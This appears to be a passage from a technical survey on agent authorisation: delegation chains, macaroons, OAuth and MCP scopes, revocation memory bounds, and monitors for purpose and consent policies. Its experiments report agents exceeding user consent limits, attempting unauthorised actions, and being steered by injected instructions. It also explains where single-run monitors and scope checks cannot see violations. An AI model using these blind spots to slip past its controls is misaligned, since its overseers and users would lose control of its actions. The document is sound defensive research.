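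Timeouts complicate this. Suppose agent A sends its order and gets no reply, so the system doesn't know whether the shop processed it. If the system releases the reservation, agent B could buy a second item, but if it keeps the reservation, the agents may end up with nothing. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping it until the shop confirms what happened. A retry should also carry the same identifier as the original order, so a shop that checks for duplicates can ignore it.

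Conventional programs retry by sending the same request again. An agent may instead make a new plan, such as splitting the order or trying another shop, so the request identifier no longer matches. A single-use token does not help if the agent can request another. CapLease, a system described in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026), therefore counts uses of the approval itself, however many tokens the agent obtains for it.

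AGATE has limits of this kind too. By default, a user's approval covers one exact call, lasts 30 minutes and allows three uses, so approving a single purchase lets the agent make it three times. For approvals given in advance, the operator can set a maximum amount for each call and for all calls together. But separate approvals do not share a total, so two approvals for $100 each permit $200. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested exhausted approvals, retries or orders split into smaller ones.

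Shared state also makes every agent depend on the record. If an agent cannot reach it, the system must either refuse the purchase or risk exceeding the limit. An operator can reduce this dependence by dividing the budget beforehand, for example by allowing agent A to buy the one item and agent B to buy none. Agent B then cannot buy the item even if A never does, unless the system transfers the allowance.

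### Violations that no single run contains

History and shared counts are enough when one run, including everything its agents do, contains the whole violation. But some policies concern what an agent would have done in other circumstances. A rule on single runs is a set of acceptable traces, whereas a *hyperproperty* is a set of acceptable *sets* of traces, so it applies to everything the system can do as a whole. A hyperproperty is *2-safety* if every violation can be demonstrated with at most two finite traces. Noninterference is the standard example.

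Pandey and colleagues write the policy for an agent's task as Φ = *C*<sub>1</sub> ∧ *C*<sub>2</sub> ∧ *C*<sub>3</sub> ∧ *C*<sub>4</sub> ∧ *C*<sub>5</sub>, with these parts:

- *C*<sub>1</sub>, intent: every action stays within the user's task.
- *C*<sub>2</sub>, purpose: what the agent discloses depends only on information that its purpose authorises it to use.
- *C*<sub>3</sub>, provenance: outputs do not come from untrusted sources, or from other domains, in ways the policy forbids.
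- *C*<sub>4</sub>, consent: disclosures stay within what the user agreed to, both one by one and in total.
- *C*<sub>5</sub>, delegation: the agent uses delegated authority only after a fresh check that it is still valid.

A monitor that observes enough of a single run can enforce every part except purpose, but for some data flows in *C*<sub>3</sub> it can do so only by being stricter than necessary.

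To define the purpose rule, let low(*t*) be the request and other non-sensitive inputs in trace *t*, hi(*t*) the sensitive information the agent may read, and obs(*t*) what it discloses. A function *D* picks out the part of the sensitive information that the purpose authorises. Another function, α, picks out the aspects of a disclosure that matter to the policy. A set of traces *S* obeys *C*<sub>2</sub> if, for all *t* and *t*′ in *S*,

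low(*t*) = low(*t*′) and *D*(hi(*t*)) = *D*(hi(*t*′)) ⇒ α(obs(*t*)) = α(obs(*t*′)).

In other words, two runs that agree on everything the agent may take into account must also agree on what it discloses.

In their example, a user asks an assistant to find a time for a team meeting and lets it share which slots are free. The assistant can see why the other slots are busy, but its offer must not depend on the reasons. Two of its possible runs are:

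| | Run *a* | Run *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Find a time for a team meeting | The same |
| Free slots | 10 and 11, among others | The same |
| Reason that another slot is busy | Ordinary meeting | Confidential interview |
| Slot offered | 10 | 11 |

Either offer is fine by itself, since both slots are free. But which slot is offered depends on the reason, so a colleague who has noticed the pattern can tell from an offer of slot 11 that there is an interview.

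Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that observes one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect *any* violation of *C*<sub>2</sub>. Take any trace *t*, and consider a system that can produce only *t*. The rule compares *t* only with itself, and the disclosures are equal, so the system obeys *C*<sub>2</sub> and an alarm on *t* would be false. The monitor therefore cannot raise an alarm on *t*. The same holds for every trace, including both runs in the example.

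The proof holds however intelligent the monitor is and whatever it sees within the run, so a better language model would not help. The proof does depend on the agent having some freedom, because the rule matters only if two possible runs can have the same request and authorised information but differ in what they disclose. If the user adds a rule that the assistant must always offer the earliest free slot, an ordinary monitor can catch a wrong offer of slot 11 without comparing it to another run. This works for choosing a slot, but nobody could fix the wording of every email beforehand.

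### Experiments with judges, guards and agents

Pandey and colleagues gave the calendar runs to nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked them to approve or block each action. Each model judged ten versions of the scenario three times each. Eight models never blocked an action in these runs. Kimi-K2.6 blocked something in 3 of its 30 cases, but also in 1 of 30 harmless ones, so it was probably just being cautious. All nine blocked an obvious attack every time. When they saw both runs together, eight models detected the violation in all 30 cases, and Llama-4-Maverick did so in 17.

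The researchers also placed six existing safeguards on a scale according to what each one observes. They divided the five parts of the policy into eight classes of failure:

| Safeguard | Classes it can detect, out of eight |
|---|---|
| A person approves each tool call | 0 |
| Task Shield | 1 |
| RTBAS | 3 |
| CaMeL | 5 |
| Fides | 7 |
| SAFEFLOW | 7 |

None of the safeguards compares runs, so none detects a purpose violation like the one in the calendar. Pandey and colleagues scored the safeguards from published designs, which they read generously, and did not run the software. They also counted a safeguard as missing a class of violations if it could catch them only by blocking most legitimate behaviour too.

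A separate experiment tested whether a live agent would commit a failure that a single-run monitor *can* catch. Qwen3-30B handled a calendar task in which each disclosure was acceptable but the total could exceed what the user had agreed to. It exceeded that limit in 22 of 60 runs, and in 20 of 60 with a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose. A guard that tracked the total prevented all of these failures and blocked nothing in 120 harmless runs. Another model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit, even without a guard.

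Claude Sonnet 4.6 avoided all three classes of failure the researchers tested. It ignored an injected instruction to forward a document in 10 of 10 trials, stayed within the user's consent in another 10, and showed no sign of a purpose violation in 80. With so few trials, the true failure rates could be as high as 26 percent for the first two and 3.7 percent for the third, at 95 percent confidence. The model's good behaviour does protect against these failures, but an operator who switches to another model may lose that protection, as the difference between Qwen3-30B and Gemma-4 suggests.

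### Comparing runs, or showing the agent less

An auditor can look for purpose violations by running an agent several times with the same request and the same free slots but different reasons for the busy ones. Each comparison takes at least one extra run, and the extra runs need simulated tools so that they don't send real invitations. Someone also has to write *D* and α for each task, which is easy to get wrong. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at first seemed to show a leak, but the software was counting a word that happened to differ between replies that offered the same slots.

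Most agents also behave partly at random, so two different offers don't prove that a secret influenced them. The auditor has to test whether the offers are statistically independent of the reasons, given the request and the free slots. Pandey and colleagues prove that no finite number of runs can settle this with certainty for every possible agent. More runs make a large leak easier to find, but a small enough leak can always go undetected.

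An operator who finds comparisons impractical can accept false alarms instead. A monitor could block every disclosure after the assistant has read why a slot is busy, as strict tracking of implicit flows would. This would stop the leak in the calendar example, but it would also block nearly every legitimate invitation.

For many tasks, it is better to keep the secret from the part of the agent that writes the disclosure. If the calendar tool returned only "free" or "busy", the assistant's offer could not depend on why the user is busy. The assistant would be somewhat less useful, since it could no longer notice that a busy slot holds only an optional lunch the user would gladly move. If it needs the reasons for other work, a separate run that never sees them can choose the slot.

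## Delegation chains and revocation

If a separate run or a second agent handles part of a task, somebody has to give it the rights it needs. Dana's helper gets its right to read the draft from the assistant, which got that right from Dana. In a *delegation*, an issuer lets a recipient exercise a right as long as a set of conditions holds. For example, Dana might let the assistant use a document if it is record 12 or the draft and the time is before 18:00.

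It is easiest to compare delegations as sets of requests. Let *P*(*d*) be the set of requests that a delegation *d* allows, where each request has an operation, an object, any arguments and a time. In a chain *d*<sub>1</sub>, …, *d*<sub>*n*</sub>, the recipient of each delegation issues the next one. The chain is *attenuating* if nobody passes on more than they received, so that *P*(*d*<sub>*k*+1</sub>) ⊆ *P*(*d*<sub>*k*</sub>) at every step. If *D* is the set of requests that Dana may make, and Dana delegates only from that set, then

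*P*(*d*<sub>*n*</sub>) ⊆ … ⊆ *P*(*d*<sub>1</sub>) ⊆ *D*.

However long the chain is, its last agent gains no request through it that Dana could not have made.

This bound applies to one chain at a time. Suppose the helper also works for one of Dana's colleagues, who has given it the right to send mail. It can then read the draft with Dana's permission and mail it with the colleague's, though neither person allowed both actions. Attenuation therefore limits the permissions passed along each chain, but not the combined authority of an agent that receives permissions from several chains. A platform can avoid the problem by starting a separate helper for each task.

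### Acting on someone's behalf

A service that receives a request from the helper needs to know whose authority the helper is acting on. Abadi, Burrows and colleagues (1993) developed a logic for such questions in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*. In their notation, *A says s* means that principal *A* makes the request or statement *s*. *A* *speaks for* *B*, written *A* ⇒ *B*, if whatever *A* says also counts as said by *B*.

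If Dana declared that the assistant speaks for Dana, services would treat its requests exactly like Dana's own. Abadi and colleagues wanted a service to be able to consider both parties. A file server might refuse a workstation that it knows to be malicious, even if a legitimate user has logged in there. They therefore defined a compound principal, *B for A*, which has its own entries in access control lists. For Dana's assistant it works like this:

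1. Dana signs a certificate that delegates to the assistant.
2. The assistant sends the document store the certificate and a signed request: *assistant says Dana says "read record 12"*.
3. The store checks both signatures and concludes that *(assistant for Dana) says "read record 12"*.
4. It allows the request if the list for record 12 includes *assistant for Dana*.

If the assistant delegates to a helper, the helper's requests come from *helper for (assistant for Dana)*. The store can put this principal on the list for the draft but not on the list for record 12. Dana can also delegate in a limited *role*, such as "report author", to which the lists give fewer rights. An agent acting for Dana in this role cannot recover her full rights by itself.

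The full logic is too hard to compute with, so Abadi and colleagues restricted the form of the lists to get a practical algorithm. A chain is also useful only if a list already mentions it or groups that its members belong to. This is inconvenient if the assistant decides during a task that it needs a helper with access to just one document.

### Restrictions that a holder cannot remove

A credential can instead contain its own restrictions. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) presents one that any holder can restrict further without contacting the service that issued it. A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions called *caveats*, and a signature. The service accepts a request only if the signature is valid and the request satisfies every caveat.

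The signature comes from a *keyed hash* *H*, a function that turns a key and a message into a short string. Nobody can feasibly compute the string without the key, or work out the key from the string. The service has a secret key *K*, and each signature becomes the key for the next. If the records and the draft are in one document store, the chain from Dana to the helper is:

```
Dana holds s0:
    s0 = H(K,  identifier)

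Dana computes s1 and s2, and gives the assistant s2:
    s1 = H(s0, "document is record 12 or the draft")
    s2 = H(s1, "time is before 18:00")

The assistant computes s3 and s4, and gives the helper s4:
    s3 = H(s2, "document is the draft")
    s4 = H(s3, "operation is read")
```

Each recipient gets the identifier, all the caveats so far and only the latest signature. When the helper asks to read the draft at 17:00, the store starts from *K*, recomputes the chain and gets s4. All four caveats are true, so it allows the request. If the helper asks for record 12, the third caveat is false and the store refuses.

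If the helper deletes the last caveat so that it can write to the draft, the store requires the signature s3, but the helper has only s4 and cannot compute s3 from it. The helper can easily add a caveat such as "document is anything", but this gives it no more access because the earlier caveats still apply. The macaroon therefore enforces the subset rule at every step, regardless of the output of the helper's model. *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) formalised the security of such schemes, and Birgisson and colleagues credit it with complete proofs for three constructions.

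A caveat can also require proof from another service. For example, Dana could add one that requires the company's login service to confirm that Dana is still logged in. Whoever uses the macaroon must get a fresh proof and present it with the request. The helper's macaroon inherits this caveat. The document store needs no direct connection to the login service.

Macaroons take little computation. In tests by Birgisson and colleagues, one keyed hash took about 3 microseconds, compared with 458 for a conventional public-key signature. But only the issuing service can check a macaroon, because checking requires *K*, and anyone with *K* could also forge one. As with other tokens, anyone who copies a macaroon can use it unless a caveat ties it to a particular machine or user.

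A holder can pass on a macaroon without adding caveats. An injected instruction could cause the assistant to give the helper its own macaroon unchanged, which would let the helper read record 12. Attenuation guarantees only that the helper gets no more access than the assistant had. Dana's own caveats therefore have to be strict enough to be safe even if every later agent passes on all its access.

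### Delegation schemes for AI agents

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, lists three facts a service should be able to verify when an agent contacts it: that the other party is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for the actions in question. The proposal extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, a standard for confirming a user's identity, with credentials for agents. A company could adopt it without replacing its login system, and a service could then distinguish a user from the user's agent.

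Other designs tie credentials more closely to the task. Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, which selects permissions based on the meaning of a task and issues them as macaroons. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Google's Agent Payments Protocol binds a user's signed authorisation for a purchase to the contents of the transaction.

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, object that a token's contents are fixed once a server has issued it, and that a chain of agents would need several nested tokens. Macaroons partly answer this, since holders can narrow them later. But no holder can widen a macaroon, and cancelling one requires information from outside it. Ibrahim and Li instead keep delegations in a central graph and consult it at every request. They distinguish six types of delegation:

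- *Full*: the agent may do whatever the delegator may do.
- *Scoped*: the agent gets only some of the delegator's actions or resources.
- *Conditional*: the delegation applies only in certain circumstances, such as inside the company network.
- *Depth-bounded*: the agent may delegate onwards for at most *K* steps. With *K* = 0 it cannot delegate at all, and with *K* = 1 Dana's assistant could appoint a helper, but the helper could not appoint anyone.
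- *Temporal*: the delegation expires, or starts only at a certain time.
- *Group*: several people must approve, for example two out of three managers.

The types can be combined. A depth bound is useful even if every step is attenuating, because each additional agent is another place where data can leak or an injected instruction can take effect. The core version of the framework leaves out depth bounds and group approval, but Ibrahim and Li explain how to add both.

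Their main theorem says that an agent can use a right on an object only if there is some person for whom all of the following hold:

1. The organisation's original policy gives that person the right.
2. A chain of currently valid delegations leads from that person to the agent.
3. The agent has an active session in a scope that covers the object.

If no such person is left after an administrator removes a delegation or a condition stops holding, the next check fails. Ibrahim and Li measured how long checks took on simulated document and chat systems with up to 786,000 relations. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds, but a few slow checks raised the average to as much as 2.2 times what it was without the agents.

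The theorem limits each agent to the rights of a person, but not to the rights of the agent that appointed it. The third condition concerns only the last agent in the chain. If somebody opens a session for the helper in a scope that the assistant lacks, the helper can use rights there that the assistant could not, as long as Dana has them. Ibrahim and Li leave the ordering of scopes to whoever writes the policy, so an operator who wants strict attenuation has to check for it separately.

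### What a system must remember to revoke a right

*Revocation* is the withdrawal of a delegation. Suppose Dana gave the assistant access to the draft, and the assistant gave access to the helper. Dana then revokes the assistant's access. Whether the helper should keep its own depends on whether Dana also granted it access directly:

| | History A | History B |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | Dana → assistant → helper | The same, plus Dana → helper |
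| Helper's access now | Yes | Yes |
| Helper's access after Dana revokes Dana → assistant | No | Yes |

A system that stores only who has access now cannot distinguish these histories. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) works out how much information the system must store. Its model has a root principal, which always has the right, and *N* others. A principal has the right if a path of grants leads to it from the root, and any principal with the right may grant it or withdraw its own grants.

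The model covers two rules for revocation. Under *cascading* revocation, when the assistant loses access, its grant to the helper is permanently deleted. Under *persistent* revocation, the grant stays in the records and takes effect again if the assistant regains access.

Under either rule, at least

2<sup>*N*(*N*−1)/2</sup>

different situations can look identical in terms of who can reach whom through grants, yet require different decisions later. For *N* = 3, take Dana as the root and add a checker after the helper. Every history contains the chain Dana → assistant → helper → checker, so all three agents have access. Three further grants are optional, which gives 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 combinations. None of these grants changes who can reach whom, but a suitable series of revocations reveals each one:

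| Optional grant | Revoke these grants if they exist | The optional grant exists if |
|---|---|---|
| Dana → helper | assistant → helper | the helper still has access |
| Dana → checker | assistant → checker, helper → checker | the checker still has access |
| assistant → checker | Dana → checker, helper → checker | the checker still has access |

Any two of the eight combinations differ in at least one optional grant, and the test for that grant requires opposite answers for the two. A monitor that was in the same state for both would get one of them wrong. The monitor therefore needs at least eight internal states, or three bits of memory beyond a record of who can reach whom.

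Choi and colleagues also calculated the total memory for *r* independent rights. Without revocation, a monitor needs about *rN* bits, one for each agent and right. With revocation, it needs about *rN*<sup>2</sup>, because each of the *N* agents could have received each right from any of *N* others, including the root. If each agent may have at most Δ direct grantors for a right, the requirement grows in proportion to

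*rN*Δ log<sub>2</sub>(*eN*/Δ),

where *e* is about 2.718. For a single grantor, this is proportional to *rN* log *N*. But if the platform allows the helper only one grantor, it cannot record grants from both Dana and the assistant, and one revocation may end access that Dana meant the helper to keep.

With four rights and 20 agents, this takes only about 80 bits of storage without revocation and 1,600 with it. The difficulty is that the system has to record who granted what to whom. A real system would also have to record the conditions and expiry dates of delegations, which the model leaves out.

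### Models and the record of grants

An agent might try to track grants in its own context. Choi and colleagues tested this with pairs of cases like histories A and B. The two cases in each pair had the same current access, revocation and question, but opposite correct answers. A model got credit only if it answered both cases correctly, so it could not score by always giving the same answer.

Four open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families received an extract of the events, limited to 256 tokens. Three of them got none of the 16 pairs right, and the other got two. When they also received the correct decision from a trusted source, each got 15 or 16 pairs right. With a message in the same format but without information from the record of grants, all four got none right.

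These scores don't show how well models can reason about revocation. GPT-5.6 got none of 32 pairs right from extracts, but the two extracts in each pair were identical, so no model could have done better. It got 30 right with the full history, where models only had to repeat a decision.

In a harder test, Qwen and Gemma had to maintain the record themselves, reading events in batches of eight and keeping notes of up to 1,024 tokens. Qwen got 57 of 96 pairs right and Gemma 61. When they were given the exact record, which would have fitted into the notes, they got 94 and 88. Gemma sometimes answered wrongly even though its notes contained enough information for the right answer.

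The record of grants therefore belongs outside the model, together with a component that can refuse a request. Qwen attempted eight unauthorised actions in each of two sets of 128 runs. All eight went ahead when the authorisation check was only advisory, and none did when the check could block them.

### Withdrawing a credential in time

Credentials make revocation harder because copies may be anywhere. If Dana derives one macaroon for the assistant and another for the helper from the same original, the document store can cancel both by deleting the original key. Dana can cancel the assistant's macaroon alone only if, when she issued it, she included a caveat requiring fresh confirmation from a revocation service. Any macaroon that the assistant derived for the helper inherits the caveat and stops working too, while the one Dana gave the helper directly still works. This is the correct result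 for both histories.

Short lifetimes are simpler, because a credential that expires after five minutes needs no revocation service, but an agent can keep using it for up to five minutes after Dana changes her mind. Abadi and colleagues addressed a related problem, in which a user walks away from a workstation and leaves it with a certificate valid for many hours. In their design, the workstation also needs a temporary key to use the certificate, and it deletes that key when the user leaves. This stops an attacker who takes over the workstation afterwards, but it doesn't help if the workstation secretly keeps the key.

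*Provable Authority* proposes checking a delegation's current status each time someone relies on it, before issuing a single-use credential. This leaves the shortest gap between revoking a delegation and the revocation taking effect, but the agent cannot act if the status service is down. An operator could reserve these checks for payments and disclosures, and use short-lived credentials for routine reads.

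### What revocation cannot undo

Even immediate revocation applies only to what has not happened yet. Zhou and Zhang point out that its effect depends on how far an operation has progressed. For Dana's report, the possibilities are:

| Situation when Dana revokes access | What revocation does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant has not read the record | Blocks the read | Nothing |
| The assistant has read the record | Blocks further reads | Copies in its memory and the draft, which need their own controls |
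| The email is waiting in a queue | Blocks it, if the monitor checks again before sending | The draft |
| The mail service has accepted the email | Nothing | The service may be able to cancel it |
| The request to send timed out | Blocks a retry | Someone must ask the service whether the email went out |
| The recipient has the report | Nothing | The disclosure is permanent |

Cancelling the assistant's credential does not cancel a request that another service has already accepted. The platform therefore has to keep a record of each unfinished request and the grant that authorized it, even after that grant has ended.

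Stopping at the wrong moment can also do harm. In the apartment case that Bhatia and Neuman describe, a correct refusal of the letting agency's demands cost the user a deposit. They argue that security engineers judge the decision without having to live with the result, as the user does.

Their main remedy comes from databases. In the *Sagas* pattern, designers pair each step of a long transaction with a compensating action, such as cancelling a booking, that runs if a later step fails. Existing agent systems keep these actions in the workflow plan, but the letting agency's agent receives only a token and never sees the user's plan. Bhatia and Neuman therefore want the issuer to put the compensating action in the token. They note that none of the main token formats, including macaroons, provides for this.

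No compensating action can recover a forfeited deposit. In such cases, they want the system to pause before it aborts, tell the user briefly what it has completed and what aborting would lose, and let the user choose. They acknowledge that the user may be asleep, and that people who see too many warnings start approving them without reading them.

The paper also warns that easy recovery could make developers careless about checking what the user wanted. To counter this, it proposes that each reversal count permanently against the agent that caused it. The paper contains no experiments, so it does not test whether developers would become careless. Its apartment example is also invented, so it shows that current designs have a gap but not how often the gap affects users.

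A compensating action requires its own right, which must remain after the original right is revoked. If Dana revokes the assistant's permission to make payments, the assistant should still be able to cancel a pending payment. This right must be narrow, or an attacker who can cause a failure could use it to cancel legitimate bookings. Letting the user decide can also be exploited, since a dishonest agency could take the deposit first and then threaten to keep it unless the user sends more data. Users could limit this pressure by deciding before they pay which documents they will never send, even if they lose the deposit by refusing.

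## Service scopes and the task the user meant

A decision never to send certain documents protects Dana only if some component checks the assistant's requests against that decision. The service that receives a request often can't make this check, because it gets only a token with a few scopes. Many services issue these tokens through OAuth, which lets a program use part of a person's account on another service without learning the password.

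Suppose the assistant needs Dana's document store. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the access rules of the standard that connects agents to tools, sets out the usual steps:

1. The assistant's software sends Dana's browser to an *authorisation server*, which issues tokens for the store, and names the scopes it wants, such as `files:read`.
2. Dana logs in there and approves the request.
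3. The authorisation server sends the browser back with a code.
4. The software exchanges the code for an access token.
5. The software attaches the token to every request, and the store checks that the token is valid and that its scopes cover the operation.

The scope `files:read` names only a kind of operation. It covers record 40 as well as record 12, and it doesn't limit how often the assistant reads a file or whom it shows the text to. The access token expires, but its expiry doesn't depend on whether the report is finished. The software may also hold a *refresh token*, which it can exchange for new access tokens without asking Dana again. Nothing records Dana's purpose. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, points out that OAuth captures consent only once, when the user grants access, but hundreds of calls later the agent may act in ways the user never pictured.

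A valid token therefore shows that somebody gave the agent access, but not that the current request falls within what they delegated. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue for checking each tool call against the delegation instead of relying on a broad credential from the start of the session.

### Three sets of operations

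The mismatch is easier to see with three sets of operations, where each operation includes its arguments. Let *G* be the operations that the granted scopes permit, *N* those that the task needs, and *A* those that the user would accept. A good grant satisfies

*N* ⊆ *G* ⊆ *A*.

The first inclusion lets the agent finish the task, and the second keeps it within what the user would accept. Operations in *G* but not in *N* are unnecessary, and those in *G* but not in *A* are the ones to worry about.

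Here is an example with invented numbers. Dana has 500 messages in her mailbox and 40 contacts. She asks the assistant to collect the partner firm's comments on the report and mail a revised version to the recipient there. Six messages contain comments. Dana wouldn't mind if the assistant read all 30 messages from the firm, or if it sent the report to the recipient's deputy instead. The assistant receives one scope for reading mail and one for sending it. Counting one read per message and one sending of the report per contact gives:

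| | Reading messages | Sending the report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scopes permit (*G*) | 500 | 40 | 540 |
| Task needs (*N*) | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Dana would accept (*A*) | 30 | 2 | 32 |
| Permitted but not needed | 494 | 39 | 533 |
| Permitted but not acceptable | 470 | 38 | 508 |

Dana would refuse about 94 percent of the permitted operations. The count is too low, because it leaves out strangers' addresses and emails other than the report. With both scopes, the assistant could forward any of 500 messages to any of 40 contacts, for a total of 20,000 possible disclosures. These numbers don't measure danger, since one message with a password-reset link may matter more than the other 469.

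Sometimes no grant can satisfy both inclusions. If the mail service can't search by sender, the assistant has to open messages at random until it finds all six, and some of the messages it opens will be private. The task then needs operations that Dana would not accept, so *N* is no longer inside *A*. Only a different way of doing the task would help, such as a search that runs at the mail service and returns only the firm's messages.

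### Where the precision is lost

One cause of excess access is that the service offers no narrower scope. An OAuth scope is a string whose meaning the service defines, so a mail service could define one for a single folder. If Dana kept the firm's 30 messages in a folder with six private ones, such a scope would cut the unacceptable reads from 470 to six. Only the service can define and check that scope, but Dana or the assistant's developer can put a gateway in front of the service that holds the broad token and refuses requests outside the folder. This works only if the assistant has no other route to the mailbox.

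The other cause is that the system loses details when it turns a precise policy into a credential. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send a summary *S* to Alice. The written policy specifies both the summary and the recipient, but the credential grants general permission to send mail.

They state a condition that rules this out. Let *P* be the approved policy and ⟦*P*⟧ the set of effects it allows. *M*(*P*) stands for the credentials and checks that implement the policy, and ℰ(*M*(*P*)) for every effect that those controls would let through. A function α translates concrete effects, such as a message to a particular address, into the policy's vocabulary. The implementation preserves the policy if

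α(ℰ(*M*(*P*))) ⊆ ⟦*P*⟧.

In the example, ⟦*P*⟧ contains one effect, "send *S* to Alice". The general credential also allows a message to Bob. α translates this into "send *S* to Bob", which isn't in ⟦*P*⟧, so the condition fails. It fails even if the agent never writes to Bob, because the condition concerns what the controls allow, not what the agent does. A test in which the agent mails only Alice would therefore not reveal the fault.

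An implementation can block some permitted emails and still satisfy the condition, but this prevents some useful work. To fix the example, the operator can either give the mail service the missing restrictions to check or enforce them before the request reaches the service.

A program can check the condition under three assumptions. The policy and the descriptions of what tools do must be in a language simple enough that the condition is always decidable. The agent must have no route around the controls. And α must never leave out a resource that a call might reach. Suppose the address "alice-team" belongs to a mailing list that includes Bob. If α translates it as "Alice", the check will pass and Bob will get the summary.

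Zhou and Zhang suggest that tools come with *effect contracts*, which list what each operation may access, send and change. A contract that lists too much makes the system block permitted work, and one that lists too little lets unauthorised effects through. Somebody also has to update the contract when the tool changes. For example, a tool may start forwarding data to another company but keep the same name and arguments, and an old grant should no longer cover it.

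Satisfying the condition doesn't guarantee that the policy is what the user wanted. If Dana approves a policy with the wrong recipient, a perfect implementation will enforce the mistake. The condition keeps *G* inside the policy, but somebody still has to make sure the policy is inside *A*. Zhou and Zhang recommend showing the user the exact limits at approval and recording that version, so that later checks enforce the policy the user saw.

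### Finer requests and narrower tokens

Two extensions of OAuth can carry more of a policy to the service. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023) wrote *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, the standard known as RFC 9396, which lets a program ask for access with structured data in place of a bare scope. For Alice's summary, the request might include:

```
[{
  "type": "mail_delivery",
  "actions": ["send"],
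  "recipient": "Alice",
  "document": "summary S",
  "max_uses": 1
}]
```

The type determines which other fields may appear and what they mean. The standard supplies a few common fields, such as *actions*, but the mail service would have to define the last three itself. The authorisation server must reject a type it doesn't support, so a developer can't make up a restriction and wrongly assume somebody will enforce it. The user can see the details before approving.

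This solves the translation problem only if the mail service checks every field each time it sends mail. For *max_uses*, it must also keep a count that persists across retries. If the approval page displays Alice's name but the mail service ignores that field, the user will think the permission is narrower than it is.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), or RFC 8693, describes how a program can present one token to the authorisation server and ask for another, which can have fewer scopes or be valid for a different service. When Dana's assistant brings in the helper, the next agent in the chain, the platform could exchange Dana's token for one that only reads drafts, if the document store has such a scope. The new token can name Dana as the person the helper acts for and the helper as the *actor*, so both parties stay visible, much as they do in Abadi and colleagues'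 logic.

The token can also list earlier actors, but under the standard, services must ignore them when deciding access. A store whose operator distrusts the assistant therefore can't use the list as grounds for refusing the helper. Token exchange also doesn't guarantee attenuation, because the authorisation server decides how much authority the new token carries. The exchange normally leaves the original token valid. If the assistant holds both tokens, an injected instruction can make it use the broader one, so a component outside the assistant should keep the original and perform the exchange.

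### The Model Context Protocol's current rules

The latest version of the Model Context Protocol is dated 28 July 2026. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) announces the next one for 30 March 2027. The current access rules are optional, and they build on a selection of OAuth standards that includes neither rich authorization requests nor token exchange.

Their clearest benefit is that each token is valid for only one server. The assistant's software must name the server it wants a token for, and a server must reject any token issued for another. Suppose Dana connects the assistant to a note-taking server that turns out to be malicious. That server receives a token with every request, but it can't use the token to read her mail, because the mail server will refuse it. Servers also must not pass on the tokens they receive, which removes one way of creating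 a confused deputy.

When the assistant first contacts the document store without a token, the store should refuse and name the scopes the request requires, such as `files:read`, which the assistant then requests. The store may choose these scopes based on a call's arguments, so the protocol allows a scope limited to one folder or document. If the store names no scopes, the assistant requests every scope on the store's published list, so that list should contain only the minimum for basic use.

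The rules make it easy to gain scopes and say little about giving them up. Suppose the assistant later tries to save the draft. The store refuses and names `files:write`, and the software requests a new token. If *G* is the set of scopes it has requested so far and *C* the set that the store has just named, it asks for

*G* ∪ *C*.

The new token covers both reading and writing, so the assistant keeps the access it needs and Dana sees fewer approval pages. But the assistant can still write after it has saved the draft. If it then reads a record with a hidden instruction to overwrite other files and follows it, the store will accept the calls. Software could avoid this by keeping a separate token for writing and discarding it after the save, though the next save would need another approval.

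Servers that run on the user's own machine and communicate with the agent directly, not over HTTP, should not follow these rules. They take their credentials from the environment in which they run. Surapani and colleagues cite work by Bühler and colleagues showing that servers for the protocol often run with broad access to the host machine. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists agent identity and security for companies among the priorities for coming releases, so some of this may change.

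### AC4A: permissions on particular resources

A monitor between the agent and the service can enforce finer permissions than the service itself offers. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) is one such monitor, and it checks both calls to services and what an agent sees in a web browser. Each application arranges its resources in a tree, and a permission pairs an action with a set of those resources. In a calendar, for example, years contain months and months contain days, so permission to read June 2026 covers every day in June but nothing in July, and doesn't allow the agent to create an event.

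For each call, the application supplies a *permission function*, which takes the name of the operation and its actual arguments and returns the permissions the call requires. A second function from the application works out what is still missing:

difference(*need*, *have*) → *remaining*.

AC4A starts with everything the call needs and subtracts each permission the agent holds for that action. It allows the call only if nothing remains. Suppose the assistant asks for Dana's events from 1 January to 15 February, and the permission function works in whole months, so the call needs both January and February. If the assistant may read only January, February remains and AC4A refuses the call. The user then sees which permission was missing and can decide whether to grant it.

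In Zhou and Zhang's terms, the permission function serves as α, and AC4A cannot check it. If the function mistakenly reports that the call needs only January, AC4A will allow the call, and the assistant will also see half of February. Sharma and Grossman consider the work of writing and maintaining these mappings the most important practical limitation.

Their requirement for the difference function is also too weak. They state that the check is sound as long as the function never returns resources outside the original need. A function that always returns nothing meets this requirement, but it would let an agent with permission to read a single day read the whole calendar. For security, the function must never omit a resource the agent still lacks.

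For web pages, a configuration file lists which elements show protected resources, and AC4A covers those elements before the agent sees the page. Elements that match no entry stay visible. This is practical because most of a page is headings and menus, but a missing or outdated entry exposes data. Sharma and Grossman wrote a working file for Outlook Calendar without Microsoft's involvement. If Microsoft redesigned the page so that the calendar grid no longer matched its entry, the agent would see all of Dana's appointments until somebody updated the file.

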